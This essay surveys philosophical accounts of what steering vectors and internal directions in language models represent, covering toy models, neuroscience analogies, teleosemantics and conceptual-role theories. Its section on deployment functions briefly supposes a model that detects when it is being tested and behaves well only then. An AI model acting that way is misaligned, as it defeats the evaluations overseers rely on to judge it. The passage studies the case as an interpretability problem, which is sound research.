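Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate experiment appears to show directly that the rest of the model uses a feature. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, note that the Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to the bridge under many descriptions, and that only the bridge produces its strongest responses. They grant that a sceptic could accept this and still deny that the feature is about the bridge, since any system that predicts text well will contain variables that correlate with whatever produced the text. They answer that amplifying the feature makes Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the bridge, so the feature is "more than a passive correlate". In their view, the system uses the feature to generate its output.

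The experiment shows that changing the feature can steer the model, but not whether the model uses the feature in normal operation, or whether it treats the feature as information about the bridge. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Position*. They say that steering identifies a "control handle", while saying that a model represents a concept means that an internal variable for that concept takes part in the model's own computation. They examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them.

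### A toy model of truth and tone

A very small model shows how steering can succeed when the model never uses the property in question. Suppose each activation has two entries, (t, c). The entry t is 1 if a statement is true and −1 if it is false, while c is 1 if its tone is confident and −1 if it is hesitant. The rest of the model computes 3c and converts it into a probability of answering "true":

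P("true") = 1 / (1 + e^(−3c))

The number t does not appear in this formula, so the model's answers depend entirely on tone.

A researcher who wants a truth direction writes pairs of statements, one true and one false, but accidentally makes all the true ones confident and all the false ones hesitant. The true statements then have the activation (1, 1) and the false ones (−1, −1). The difference-of-means vector is (2, 2), which points along (1, 1), and a probe in this direction sorts the pairs perfectly.

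Steering also works. Adding (2, 2) to a false statement's activation moves it from (−1, −1) to (1, 1) and raises the probability that the model answers "true" from 5% to 95%. The researcher has a direction that predicts truth without error and controls the model's answer, and might well report that the model represents truth.

The table gives the probability of "true" for all four kinds of statement, including the two that the researcher left out.

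| Statement | Activation | Unedited | After adding (2, 2) | With t set to 0 | With c set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, confident | (1, 1) | 95% | over 99% | 95% | 50% |
| False, hesitant | (−1, −1) | 5% | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| False, confident | (−1, 1) | 95% | over 99% | 95% | 50% |
| True, hesitant | (1, −1) | 5% | 95% | 5% | 50% |

Setting t to 0 removes the information about truth but not about tone, and none of the model's answers change. By Harding's test, the model therefore does not use the information about truth in its activations.

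Suppose a second model computes 3t and ignores tone, so it answers by truth where the first answers by tone. Steering with α times (1, 1) adds 3α to the total in both models, so the researcher can't tell them apart on these pairs at any steering strength.

Ablating the whole component along (1, 1) doesn't distinguish the two models. It turns every activation in the original pairs into (0, 0), and both models then answer "true" half the time. This edit fails Harding's control condition because it also destroys the information about tone. The researcher can't discover this failure from the original pairs, because a probe for truth and a probe for tone are the same probe on them. To separate the two, the researcher needs false statements made confidently and true statements made hesitantly.

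Those statements are informative even without an edit. The first model answers "true" to a confident falsehood 95% of the time, and the second 5% of the time. Such natural variation shows which property the output follows when a statement has one but not the other. It shows the model working normally, but it can't establish that the activation causes the output, because some other property could affect both.

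Ablation tests for causation, but a null result can mislead. Suppose a third model used whichever of t and c was larger. On a true, confident statement, setting t to 0 would change nothing, because c would still be 1. But t would decide the answer when a statement was true and hesitant. Yetman compares this to a house that a grease fire and a lightning strike set alight at the same moment, where preventing only one would not have saved it. Researchers can check for this in a network by rerunning the same input with each possible cause removed in turn, then with both removed.

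Truth and tone might sometimes be impossible to separate. If they varied together throughout the training data and no edit could change one without the other, Harding would accept that it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent.

Beckmann and Queloz could fairly reply that the Golden Gate evidence is much better than the toy researcher's. The score t + c passes one of their tests, since only true statements reach its maximum of 2. But it gives hesitant truths the same score as confident falsehoods, so a broader set of texts would reveal the confound. A simple confound is unlikely for the Golden Gate feature, because it is hard to think of a property like tone that is shared by all the photographs and texts in several languages that activate it.

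The Othello edits are even stronger evidence. Flipping one square changes which moves are legal, depending on the surrounding pieces, and the network's predictions changed to match. A direction that only made some moves more likely would not produce that pattern.

### Amplification beyond normal values

The size of the intervention, ten times the feature's maximum, weakens the Golden Gate evidence. Harding warns that moving an activation far from its usual values may cause strange behaviour, and that the effect can grow with each later layer.

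Networks contain many units that stay at or near zero until their input passes a threshold. Suppose the toy model includes one and computes 3c + max(0, t − 4). On ordinary text t never exceeds 1, so the extra term is always zero and truth still has no effect on any answer. But if a researcher sets t to 10 on a false, hesitant statement, the extra term becomes 6, the total rises from −3 to 3, and the probability of "true" goes from 5% to 95%. Setting t to 1, its normal maximum, would leave the total at −3.

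An effect at ten times the maximum therefore shows that the direction can influence the output, but not that it does so in normal use. Better evidence would come from varying the score only within the range that real texts produce, and checking that the output changes by about as much as it does between those texts. For the bridge, one could also set the feature to zero while the model answers questions about San Francisco, and see whether it gets worse only at those about the bridge. Copying in an activation from another text also helps, because the model has at least produced that activation itself.

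### Stimulating motion-sensitive neurons

Neuroscientists have had to judge the same sort of evidence. In *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction*, Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990) had monkeys watch moving dots and report the overall direction of motion by looking at one of two targets. They passed small electric currents into area MT, a region of the visual cortex where neighbouring neurons tend to fire most for the same direction of motion. When the current was on, the monkeys more often chose the direction for which the neurons near the electrode fired most.

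This is steering in a brain, and many people find it convincing evidence that the neurons carry the signal monkeys use to judge motion. On its own, it would be open to the objections above, because the current might have affected something else that favoured one target.

But the researchers also recorded from the neurons, as the review *Playing the electric light orchestra* explains, so they knew which direction of motion the neurons preferred and could predict which way the judgement should shift. They applied the current while the monkey was looking at real moving dots, so it added to the activity the dots produced rather than having to create a percept from nothing. The effect was comparable to changing the strength of the motion on the screen, though its size varied a good deal between experiments.

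Other experiments provided evidence that stimulation could not. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) report that monkeys became worse at the task after chemical lesions to MT, the counterpart of ablation in a language model. They also found that MT neurons were sensitive enough to the motion to account for how well the monkeys performed. The equivalent check on a language model would be whether a direction separates true from false statements at least as well as the model's answers do. If the answers were much more accurate, the model would have to be relying on something else as well.

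Researchers also studied how the number of times a neuron fires in response to the same dots varies naturally. Leon and Shadlen (1998) describe how this variation correlates with the monkey's judgement. In one set of 60 trials, the dots had no overall direction, so the screen gave the monkey no reason to choose either target. Researchers can't study language models in quite the same way, because a network normally computes the same activations each time it processes the same text. They could instead compare statements that are matched for truth and tone but have different scores, and check whether the answers vary with the scores.

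The choice between two targets was another weakness, since any disturbance that favoured one target would have looked like a change in perceived direction. In a later version of the task, monkeys could report any direction. *A Common Cortical Circuit Mechanism for Perceptual Categorical Discrimination and Veridical Judgment*, which simulates that version on a computer, describes how stimulation could shift a monkey's report towards the stimulated neurons' preferred direction. A steering experiment that measures only whether the model answers "true" or "false" has the same weakness as the two-target task. An experiment that lets the model explain its answer would show whether steering also changed its reasons, or only its tone.

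The experimenters also controlled the dots and rewarded the monkeys for reporting the true direction, so everyone agreed on what counted as a mistake. Harding's tests need a similar standard, which the researcher supplies by choosing the task. The toy model is wrong about every confident falsehood if its task is to pick out true statements, but it makes hardly any mistakes if its task is to pick out confident ones. How the model uses its activations doesn't determine which of these is its task.

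## Content as what training selected for

Teleosemantic accounts identify a system's task from its history and explain the content of its internal states at least partly by the functions that this history gives them.

This notion of function comes from biology. A heart pumps blood and also produces pressure waves, but philosophers such as Ruth Millikan, whose 1984 work helped to found teleosemantics, hold that only pumping is its function. As *Rethinking Biological Functions* explains, this is because natural selection favoured our ancestors' hearts for pumping blood effectively, not for making pressure waves.

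A heart that can't pump is defective because pumping is still its function in this sense. Similarly, if training kept a direction in an image network because it helped the network recognise horses, then the direction has the function of detecting horses. Its activation by a cow at night is then an error, even if such cows activate it reliably. Teleosemantics thus offers a possible solution to the disjunction problem.

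### Producers and consumers

The essay *Teleosemantics* illustrates Millikan's version with the alarm calls of monkeys, which respond to a leopard alarm by running into trees, to an eagle alarm by looking up and to a snake alarm by looking down. Millikan distinguishes the producer of a call, the monkey that makes it, from its consumer, the monkey that responds. The consumer's behaviour determines the content, because a call is true when that behaviour would help the consumer survive. Climbing a tree helps a monkey avoid a leopard, so the first call means that there is a leopard, even if a rustling bush startled the caller.

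Other teleosemantic accounts explain a representation's content by what evolution or learning selected its producer to respond to. The two approaches differ on what a frog's visual state represents when the frog snaps at a pellet. Karen Neander, who defended a producer-based account, held that the state represents something small, dark and moving, which is true of the pellet. On Millikan's account, the frog misrepresents the pellet as food, because snapping benefited its ancestors only when they caught food.

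A network has producers and consumers too, since its earlier layers produce an activation and its later layers use it. Suppose the earlier layers can detect a statement's tone but not its truth, and training rewards the network for judging correctly whether statements are true. Half of the training statements are true, and tone matches truth in 90% of both the true and the false ones. As in the toy model of truth and tone, c is 1 for a confident tone and −1 for a hesitant one, but training now sets the weight k, which was fixed at 3:

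P("true") = 1 / (1 + e^(−kc))

Training raises k from 0 until the network gives confident statements a 90% probability of being true, which is how often they are true. At that point k is about 2.2, the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.1.

This network will usually answer "true" to a confident falsehood. On a consumer-based account, training linked c to the answer "true" because confident statements were usually true, so a c of 1 means that the statement is true, which here is a misrepresentation. On a producer-based account, a c of 1 means only that the tone is confident, which is correct, and the mistake comes from how the later layers use c. Saying that a truth direction misfired therefore assumes the consumer-based account.

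Biological selection works on populations that reproduce, and a network does not reproduce. The philosopher Nicholas Shea avoids this difficulty in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) by allowing learning to count as selection. For Shea, a task function is an outcome that a system produces robustly across a range of inputs and conditions, and that a process such as evolution or learning from feedback has stabilised. A state's content is then the information that explains how the system achieves that outcome. Training fits this description well. Each step compares the network's output with a target and adjusts the weights to make better outputs more likely, which strengthens the internal states that contributed to them.

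Selection, like Harding's tests, can leave content undetermined if tone matches truth in every training statement. But researchers can retrain a network on data in which tone doesn't always match truth and see which one it learns to follow, whereas biologists can't rerun the evolution of frogs. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, uses small language models as "laboratory organisms" to study this kind of selection.

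### When functions involve the world

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Even if this training gives the model's internal states functions, those functions might concern only text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) compare this to cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's example of trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words.

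Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a state is about something in the world if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about that thing, and a process of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. They think language models can meet the first condition indirectly, because the people who write their training text live in the world. In a later blog post, they point out that people also learn about quarks and ancient cities indirectly, through books, instruments and testimony.

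For the second condition, they distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting tokens, from the ultimate functions it achieves by predicting them. Their clearest case is preference tuning, a later stage of training that adjusts a model towards the answers people prefer. In their simplified example, judges compare pairs of answers only for factual accuracy, and training then makes the more accurate answer in each pair more probable and the other less probable. Success now depends on the facts, so the states that training selects for helping to produce accurate answers acquire the function of tracking those facts. The model may still get many facts wrong, since a state can have a function without always fulfilling it.

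Jumbly Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is a "relatively marginal procedure" and isn't what makes language models impressive, so it would be odd if it determined whether they have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière persuasively reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters. Many simple animals have internal states with content, and a complex system could produce impressive output without any such states. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Grindrod also proposes judging a model's output by theories of linguistic meaning instead of theories of mental content. On that approach, a model could use "honest" meaningfully because the word belongs to an existing language, but that would not show that any direction inside the model represents honesty.

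Preference tuning could also give functions to some states and not others. A direction might form while the model learns to predict text and remain after preference tuning only because nothing changed it. The general argument isn't enough to show that a particular direction has the function of tracking truth. A researcher would need evidence that tuning kept or strengthened that direction because it helped the model give accurate answers.

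Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about whether predicting text alone is enough. There are vastly more ways to describe situations than situations, so a network can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. Their example is Othello-GPT, whose directions for the board presumably emerged because they helped it predict legal moves. They expect this to happen only in limited domains, since few are as tightly governed by rules as a board game. Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) describes later work suggesting that even Othello-GPT learned many local, sometimes conflicting rules rather than one consistent method for working out the board.

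Adding images or a body does not automatically give a model's states content about the world. CLIP is trained only to match pictures with captions, so Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that its states have functions beyond matching. SayCan uses a language model to break spoken instructions into steps for a robot, but the robot's success or failure never changes the language model. By this standard, the Golden Gate feature's response to photographs is not enough to show that the feature is about the bridge. Newer robot models are better candidates for having content about the world, because training selects at least some of their states for helping to produce a physical result.

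### Human beliefs as the target

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), accepts the teleosemantic standard but argues that language models have trouble meeting it. It concludes that features in pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics (which pieces of text tend to appear together), and that fine-tuning then redirects these features towards the beliefs people express in text and in their ratings of the model's answers.

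A model's "truth direction" might be active on the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains. This is an error if training selected the direction to track truth, but the direction may be working correctly if training selected it to track what people believe. Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers and prefer the true one in 950 of them, but share a misconception about the other 50. A state that tracked truth would match the raters' preference in 950 pairs, while one that tracked their beliefs would match it in all 1,000. Training would therefore favour the second state if the network could learn either equally well.

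Coelho Mollo and Millière's point about quarks and testimony doesn't answer this objection, because it concerns how information reaches the model, not what training rewards. The fact that models can have world-involving functions while making mistakes doesn't answer it either, because here the raters make mistakes and training rewards the model for sharing them.

*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2023) stresses that a frog, by contrast, goes hungry if its detector misfires at a pellet, regardless of what anyone believes about the pellet. Cojocariu concludes that a language model gets its connection to the world from human raters. That conclusion is too broad if it is meant to cover every kind of training. When developers reward a model for code that passes a test, or a robot for picking up a cup, a shared misconception can't turn failure into success. The ICML argument is strongest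 where the reward depends on someone's opinion. Honesty is usually such a case, because a rater can see the answer but not whether the model is sincere.

The weights change in response to the ratings, not the developers' instructions. A rater who rewards a myth therefore affects the weights, even if that rating misapplies the developers' standard of accuracy. If the instructions determine what the direction is for, its function depends on the developers' intentions and not on selection alone.

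The ICML paper argues that a system can have competence relevant to the world, at least in the case of understanding, without having states directed at the world. If so, a model could be very good at answering questions about honesty even if its "honesty direction" represented only what people regard as honest.

### Functions without a history

Because teleosemantics ties content to history, two identical networks can differ in what they represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained network whose random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained model. The two would give identical answers, but the untrained network's states would represent nothing. In another case, a model trained only to predict text happens to end up with the same weights as one that also went through preference tuning. The first model would lack whatever content preference tuning gave the second.

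This is awkward for interpretability because no measurement of weights or activations could detect the difference. Someone who downloads a model without a record of its training can't recover the history that gives a direction its content.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes to drop selection history. It replaces etiological functions, which depend on how something came about, with "deployment functions", which depend on what people design, deploy or use a system to do. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training rewarded only next-token prediction. A component's function is whatever it does to help the chatbot answer them. If it helps by carrying information about truth, it misrepresents when it fails to carry that information.

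A component can have a function even if the engineers don't know it exists. Roman concrete was unusually durable in seawater because some of its minerals formed plate-like structures that resisted fractures. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would last in the sea. According to the paper, forming the structures was therefore a function of the minerals.

The proposal's main advantage is that it fits what interpretability researchers usually want to explain, which is how a model performs its current tasks. It would also let them assign content without a complete training record. But content would then change with use. If a company deploys a model first to answer medical questions and then to write soap opera dialogue, a direction active on the brain myth could be misfiring in the first use and working properly in the second, although nothing inside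 the model has changed.

A model that learned during training to recognise when it was being tested, and behaved well only then, would pose a more serious problem for alignment researchers. A direction that carries information about testing would help explain this behaviour, but it would have no deployment function, because nobody deployed the model to behave that way. An etiological account can give the direction content if training reinforced it for detecting tests, and that history is what a researcher would want to know about.

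### Steering vectors and inherited content

A difference-of-means vector has no selection history of its own, because a researcher computes it after training and the network may never have produced it. It might still inherit content from the activations used to compute it, which do have such a history.

To see what it could inherit, suppose that activations are approximately weighted sums of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, as a sparse autoencoder assumes, and that training selected each of these directions for something. Subtracting one average from another then gives:

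v ≈ Δ₁d₁ + Δ₂d₂ + …

Here Δ₁ is the average weight of the first direction on honest texts minus its average weight on dishonest ones. Suppose these averages are 4 and 1 for d₁, a direction selected to track honesty, and 2.5 and 0.5 for d₂, one selected to track politeness. The vector is then 3d₁ + 2d₂. Training may have favoured each direction, but it never favoured combining them in a 3 to 2 ratio, which came from the researcher's choice of texts.

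If honesty were the only difference between the texts, v would point along d₁. Adding it would be like playing a recording of a monkey's leopard call through a loudspeaker. On Millikan's account, the recording still means that there is a leopard, because the listeners' response to such calls evolved when the calls coincided with leopards. The steered activation would likewise represent the text as honest, and would misrepresent it if the text were dishonest. A producer-based account has less reason to agree, because the earlier layers did not produce the added vector.

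A vector that mixes honesty and politeness is a harder case. If later layers use the two separately, the vector affects both, so it has two contents and the label "honesty" describes only one. If later layers respond to the mixture in a way that they don't respond to either part alone, that response has no history of success to give it content. Similarly, a mixture of leopard and eagle alarm calls might make monkeys react in a new way, but that wouldn't make it an alarm for a third kind of predator.

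A vector that lies between selected directions can still have content if training selected a whole system of states. Millikan's standard example is the honeybee dance, whose angle indicates the direction of nectar. A dance at an angle no bee has used before still has a meaning, because evolution selected the rule that relates angles to directions. A network might have a similar rule for colours, so that a point halfway between red and yellow would represent orange. To claim that a point between honesty and politeness has content in this way, a researcher would have to find a rule that gives it a meaning and show that the network relied on that rule during training.

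Coelho Mollo and Millière also warn that a network's contents may be partly or wholly "alien", because its training rewards distinctions that people don't make. A vector that looks like a mixture of two features might then represent a single property that English has no word for, in which case the researcher would have mislabeled the two features.

A steering vector can acquire a function later. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) notes that researchers can embed a steering edit in a model's weights instead of adding the vector at each run. If developers then train the edited model further, the vector becomes subject to selection. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that even a brief period of fine-tuning would begin to give functions to a network with no history, so further training should begin to give the vector a function too. But that function would be whatever the new training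 rewarded the vector for doing, which might not be honesty.

On the deployment account, the vector might not need this training to have a function. If a company adds the vector to make its chatbot more honest, and the vector helps, it has a deployment function from the start. But it would represent honesty only if its function were to carry information about honesty, and a fixed vector that the company adds to every activation carries no information about the particular text.

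### Other sources of a standard

Other accounts take the standard for error from something other than the model's training history. In Harding's tests, the investigator chooses the task. If correcting the activation makes the model reject the brain myth, then the truth direction misfired if the task is to identify facts, but it may not have if the task is to predict what most people would say. Millière and Buckner therefore think Harding's misrepresentation test is a diagnostic that works only once a separate theory provides the standard, and they credit a similar point to the philosopher David Chalmers. They are right that without such a theory, the test can't show that the direction was wrong by the model's own standard, though that may not matter to an engineer who has already decided what the model should do.

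Buckner has proposed a forward-looking account, on which a state represents whatever the system's own error correction is disposed to make it indicate better over time. If a model checked the brain myth against a textbook, lowered the direction's score and then did better on similar claims, the original score was an error by the model's own standard. This account is hard to apply to a network whose weights no longer change and whose adjustments last only as long as a conversation.

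Correction could also come from other people. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), meaning belongs to a practice in which people give and assess reasons, and a model's internal states can't supply it. Those states leave out much of the world, but "nothing in the system determines which losses are correct". On this view, the model's answer about the brain is wrong because people who know better can correct it. The direction helped cause the wrong answer, but saying that the direction misfired applies a human standard to part of the machine. Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that a language model represents a class of appropriate text that its makers construct, which gives them a similar role.

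On the most deflationary view, the standard need not be a fact about the model. The philosopher Frances Egan argues that a computational theory of a mechanism specifies the mathematical function it computes. When scientists add that the mechanism represents edges, for example, they are giving an explanatory gloss that connects the computation to the ability they want to understand. Different purposes can justify different glosses. How scientists talk gives this view some support. Millière and Buckner note that philosophers including Rosa Cao have discussed the multiple and conflicting ways researchers in different fields use the word "representation".

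For Egan, the theory of a truth direction would state how the network computes the score and how later layers use it. "The direction misfired" would be convenient shorthand for the score being high when someone interested in truth would have wanted it low. Someone studying popular opinion could call the same score correct, and no further fact would settle which of them was right. They would still have to agree on what the network computes and on what changing the score would do.

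## Concepts as roles in inference

A chess player who is missing a knight can use a bottle cap instead. The cap is then the knight, because any piece that moves and captures like a knight is one, whatever it is made of. Conceptual-role accounts treat concepts similarly. On these accounts, a state is the concept of a lie if it follows from and leads to the right other states, whatever the state itself is like.

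The philosophers Gilbert Harman and Ned Block developed influential versions of this view. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) repeats one of Block's examples, the equation f = ma. The equation relates force, mass and acceleration to one another without exactly defining any of them. Most people who use it can't say much about what force ultimately is, but their thoughts about force are still meaningful.

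The concept of a lie is tied to belief, assertion, intention and blame in much the same way. Suppose Ann tells Bob that the last train has gone. If someone with the concept learns that Ann knew the train hadn't left and wanted Bob to miss it, they will conclude that she lied. They may then blame her and doubt what she says next. If they later learn that she had misread the timetable, they will withdraw that conclusion. A state that responded to the false statement but not to what Ann believed would be a concept of falsehood at best.

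### Possession conditions and generality

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke made this more exact by identifying each concept with what a thinker must do to possess it. To possess the concept *and*, a thinker must find it compelling, without further argument, to infer a conjunction from its two statements and each statement from the conjunction. There is no agreed condition for *lie*, but a rough one might require a thinker to be ready to judge that Ann lied if they accept that, in order to deceive, she asserted something she believed to be false. The thinker must also be ready to infer from "Ann lied" that she did not believe what she said.

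Peacocke distinguishes a concept from the mental representation that realises it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts*, one of his reasons is that different people can represent the same concept differently. Two networks could likewise have different "lie" directions and still share the concept, provided both met the condition for having it.

Gareth Evans added a requirement on how concepts combine, the Generality Constraint. Anyone who can think that Ann lied must also be able to think that Bob lied, if they can think about Bob, and that Ann is tired, if they know what being tired is. Suppose a network's "lie" state worked properly in sentences about politicians but had no effect in sentences about nurses. By Evans's standard, the network would have something narrower than the concept of a lie, however well the state performed on test sentences about politicians.

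### Vectors with roles

Piantadosi and Hill apply the conceptual-role account to language models in reply to a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. The octopus has never seen a coconut and could not pick one out. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on text cannot learn meanings, because it has no access to what words refer to.

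Piantadosi and Hill answer that many words don't get their meaning from reference. "Perpetual motion machine" has a meaning but refers to nothing. A postage stamp could be made of clear glass or be larger than a house and still be a stamp, as long as people paid for it and attached it to a letter to have the letter delivered. When credit cards appeared, anyone who understood stamps knew at once that a card could pay for one. Text is evidence of such relations between concepts because people who had the concepts wrote it. For Piantadosi and Hill, whether a model has learned these relations is an empirical question that neither its architecture nor its training data can settle. This view conflicts with accounts that say a model's content is determined by what training selected.

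An older objection is that vectors are the wrong format for concepts because thoughts have structure. "Ann lied to Bob" and "Bob lied to Ann" contain the same parts in different arrangements. In *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues (2024) reply that several methods can encode such structure in vectors. One of them, tensor product coding, is easy to show with a small example.

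Let Ann be (1, 0) and Bob be (0, 1). Adding the two gives (1, 1) whoever lied to whom. Tensor product coding first binds each person to a part in the event. Let the speaker's part be (1, 0) and the hearer's part (0, 1). Multiplying each entry of a person's vector by each entry of a part's vector gives a two-by-two grid, and adding the grids for the two people gives:

Ann lied to Bob: Ann ⊗ speaker + Bob ⊗ hearer = [1 0; 0 1]

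Bob lied to Ann: Bob ⊗ speaker + Ann ⊗ hearer = [0 1; 1 0]

The semicolon separates the rows. A later layer can recover the speaker by multiplying the grid by the speaker vector, which gives (1, 0), or Ann, in the first case and (0, 1), or Bob, in the second. Any person can fill either part, so the code allows the recombination that Evans asked for. This proves that vectors can support such recombination, but not that a given model uses this kind of code.

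### Why a direction has no role by itself

Piantadosi and colleagues hold that the meaning of a vector "cannot be determined in isolation". They explain why with Church encoding, the technique of making one system's operations mirror another's. Most processors have no built-in fractions, so a program can store a/b as the pair (a, b) and add fractions by the rule:

(a, b) + (c, d) = (ad + cb, bd)

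With this rule, (1, 2) + (1, 3) = (5, 6), which is correct, since a half plus a third is five sixths. A program that used pairs for map positions would add the same two pairs and get (2, 5). Whether (1, 2) is a fraction or a position depends on the operations that use it, not on anything in the pair itself.

The same holds for a direction in a network. Suppose that one layer writes an activation h and the next reads the score w · h. Now rotate everything the first layer writes, and everything the second reads with, by the same rotation R. Rotations preserve dot products, so:

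(Rw) · (Rh) = w · h

The network behaves exactly as before, although its "lie" direction may now point where its "Tuesday" direction used to, so a direction's content can't be determined by where it points. On a conceptual-role account, the candidate for a concept is therefore the direction together with the computations that write it and read it. A file that contains only a steering vector does not contain a concept on this account.

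### Structural correspondence

A related family of accounts focuses on whether relations among internal states mirror relations among things in the world, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Language models provide many possible examples. Abdou and colleagues (2021), for instance, found that the activations for colour words were arranged somewhat like the colours themselves, with similar colours close together.

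Such matches are easy to find, because almost any structure resembles some other structure. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), the philosopher Iwan Williams therefore argues that a correspondence gives content to a state only if the system exploits the correspondence in a way that explains the system's success. Checking this involves two tests.

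The processing must be sensitive to the internal relation. Slight colour differences between a person's neurons might happen to mirror something in the person's surroundings, but nothing in the brain responds to those differences. Some relations between activations do meet this requirement. Merullo and colleagues found that a model answered questions about capitals partly by adding a vector to the activation for the country. The vector they extracted from a prompt about Poland and Warsaw also turned China into Beijing and Somalia into Mogadishu, though in 37% of cases it had no effect.

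Success must also depend on how well the internal structure matches the one it supposedly represents. This is harder to show for a language model, because patterns in how words occur together also reflect relations in the world. A model might use the fact that "France" and "Paris" often occur together, and match the real relation between countries and capitals only as a side effect. Williams suggests testing cases where the two structures differ. For example, people may well mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital. A researcher would change the activations to match one structure or the other more closely, and see which change improves the model's performance more.

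Chen and colleagues (2023) did half of this experiment. They found that models got worse at naming a city's country when the city's activations were moved away from its true coordinates, but they didn't test the rival structure. They also scored the models on whether their answers were true. These models had learned only to predict text, and Williams thinks success for such models means giving the probable answer.

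### Validity and plausibility

Logic is a good test of roles because validity and truth have similar uses but differ in a precise way. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even if all the premises are false. For example, "All canines are cats, and all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats" is valid, given that canines exist.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models on 1,280 arguments of this kind. Half had conclusions that were true in the real world, which the paper calls plausible, and half had false ones. When Qwen2.5-32B had to answer without reasoning first, its accuracy depended heavily on the conclusion:

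| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 60.9% |
| Invalid argument | 67.5% | 98.0% |

The paper measures this bias as the average accuracy lost when validity and plausibility conflict. Here the losses are 39.1 points (100 − 60.9) and 30.5 points (98.0 − 67.5), which average about 35 percentage points.

The researchers then computed two difference-of-means vectors from the model's activations just before its answer. The validity vector separated arguments the model called valid from those it called invalid, and the plausibility vector separated statements it called true from those it called false. In the layers where steering worked well, their cosine similarity was roughly 0.5 to 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Adding the plausibility vector also made the model call invalid arguments valid, and adding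 the validity vector made it call false statements true.

If a direction leads as readily to "true" as to "valid", it doesn't have the role of validity, and it may not have the role of truth either. Both judgements are endorsements, so the shared part could be a general direction for endorsement, close to the point where the model chooses its answer. The researchers ruled out the simplest version of this worry, that any two yes-or-no tasks would give similar vectors. The validity vector had a similarity of only 0.10 to 0.13 with a vector for whether one category contains another, and −0.12 to −0.17 with one for harmlessness. But neither of those tasks involves endorsing a claim.

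Letting the model reason step by step cut the bias from 35 points to about 10. Across the ten models, however, the two vectors were about as similar with step-by-step reasoning as without it. A model can therefore grasp the difference between validity and truth much better while the vectors overlap just as much. Judging the models' concept of validity by the geometry alone would miss this improvement, which came from what the models did with their activations over many steps.

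The researchers also tried to remove the bias by adding the average activation on the validity task minus the average on the plausibility task. In Qwen2.5-32B, this reduced the bias to 7 points, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, so the change mostly spread the errors more evenly. In Qwen3-14B, accuracy improved as well, from 86.5% to 96.7%.

### Defining a concept and applying it

A concept's role can also be incomplete when a model can describe the concept but not use it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) describe this failure in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

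They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed at 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They also misclassified about 27% of examples, where guessing would have misclassified half. (The paper doubles this last figure, to 0.55, so that 1 stands for chance.)

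The argument is that a correct definition may be weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a person. A teacher can trust a pupil who defines a haiku correctly, because people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways, and a correct definition rules those out. A model may misunderstand them in ways no person would, and then the definition rules out much less. This reasoning is sound, but the failure rates would be more informative with a human baseline for comparison. The researchers judged from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes. That is plausible for rhymes but less obvious for cognitive biases in Reddit posts, where someone who can define the sunk cost fallacy might well disagree with the experts about a particular case.

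The rates are also out of date, since the seven models were released in 2024 and early 2025. Even then, one result varied greatly with the kind of model. When the researchers asked models for an example of a concept and later asked them whether it was one, GPT-4o scored 0.64 for inconsistency, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is chance. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, scored 0.03 and 0.04. Those two still did poorly on a broader automated test, in which models wrote new questions, answered them and marked the answers.

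A researcher looking for a "lie" direction can run into the same split. Texts that explain what lying is might yield a different direction from texts in which somebody lies. If the model used the direction from the explanatory texts only to give definitions, steering along it could produce excellent definitions without changing the model's judgements about Ann and Bob.

### Representations a model can report

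Anthropic's 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examines how much a single direction does. For each token (roughly, each word) in the model's vocabulary, the researchers found a direction that, on average over a thousand prompts, makes the model more likely to say that token now or later. They could then swap one token's direction for another's inside the model without changing the rest of the activation.

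Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the direction for "spider" was active in the model's middle layers. Swapping it for the "ant" direction changed the answer to 6. Across 50 prompts that required an unstated step like this, similar swaps produced the answer matching the new direction 70% of the time.

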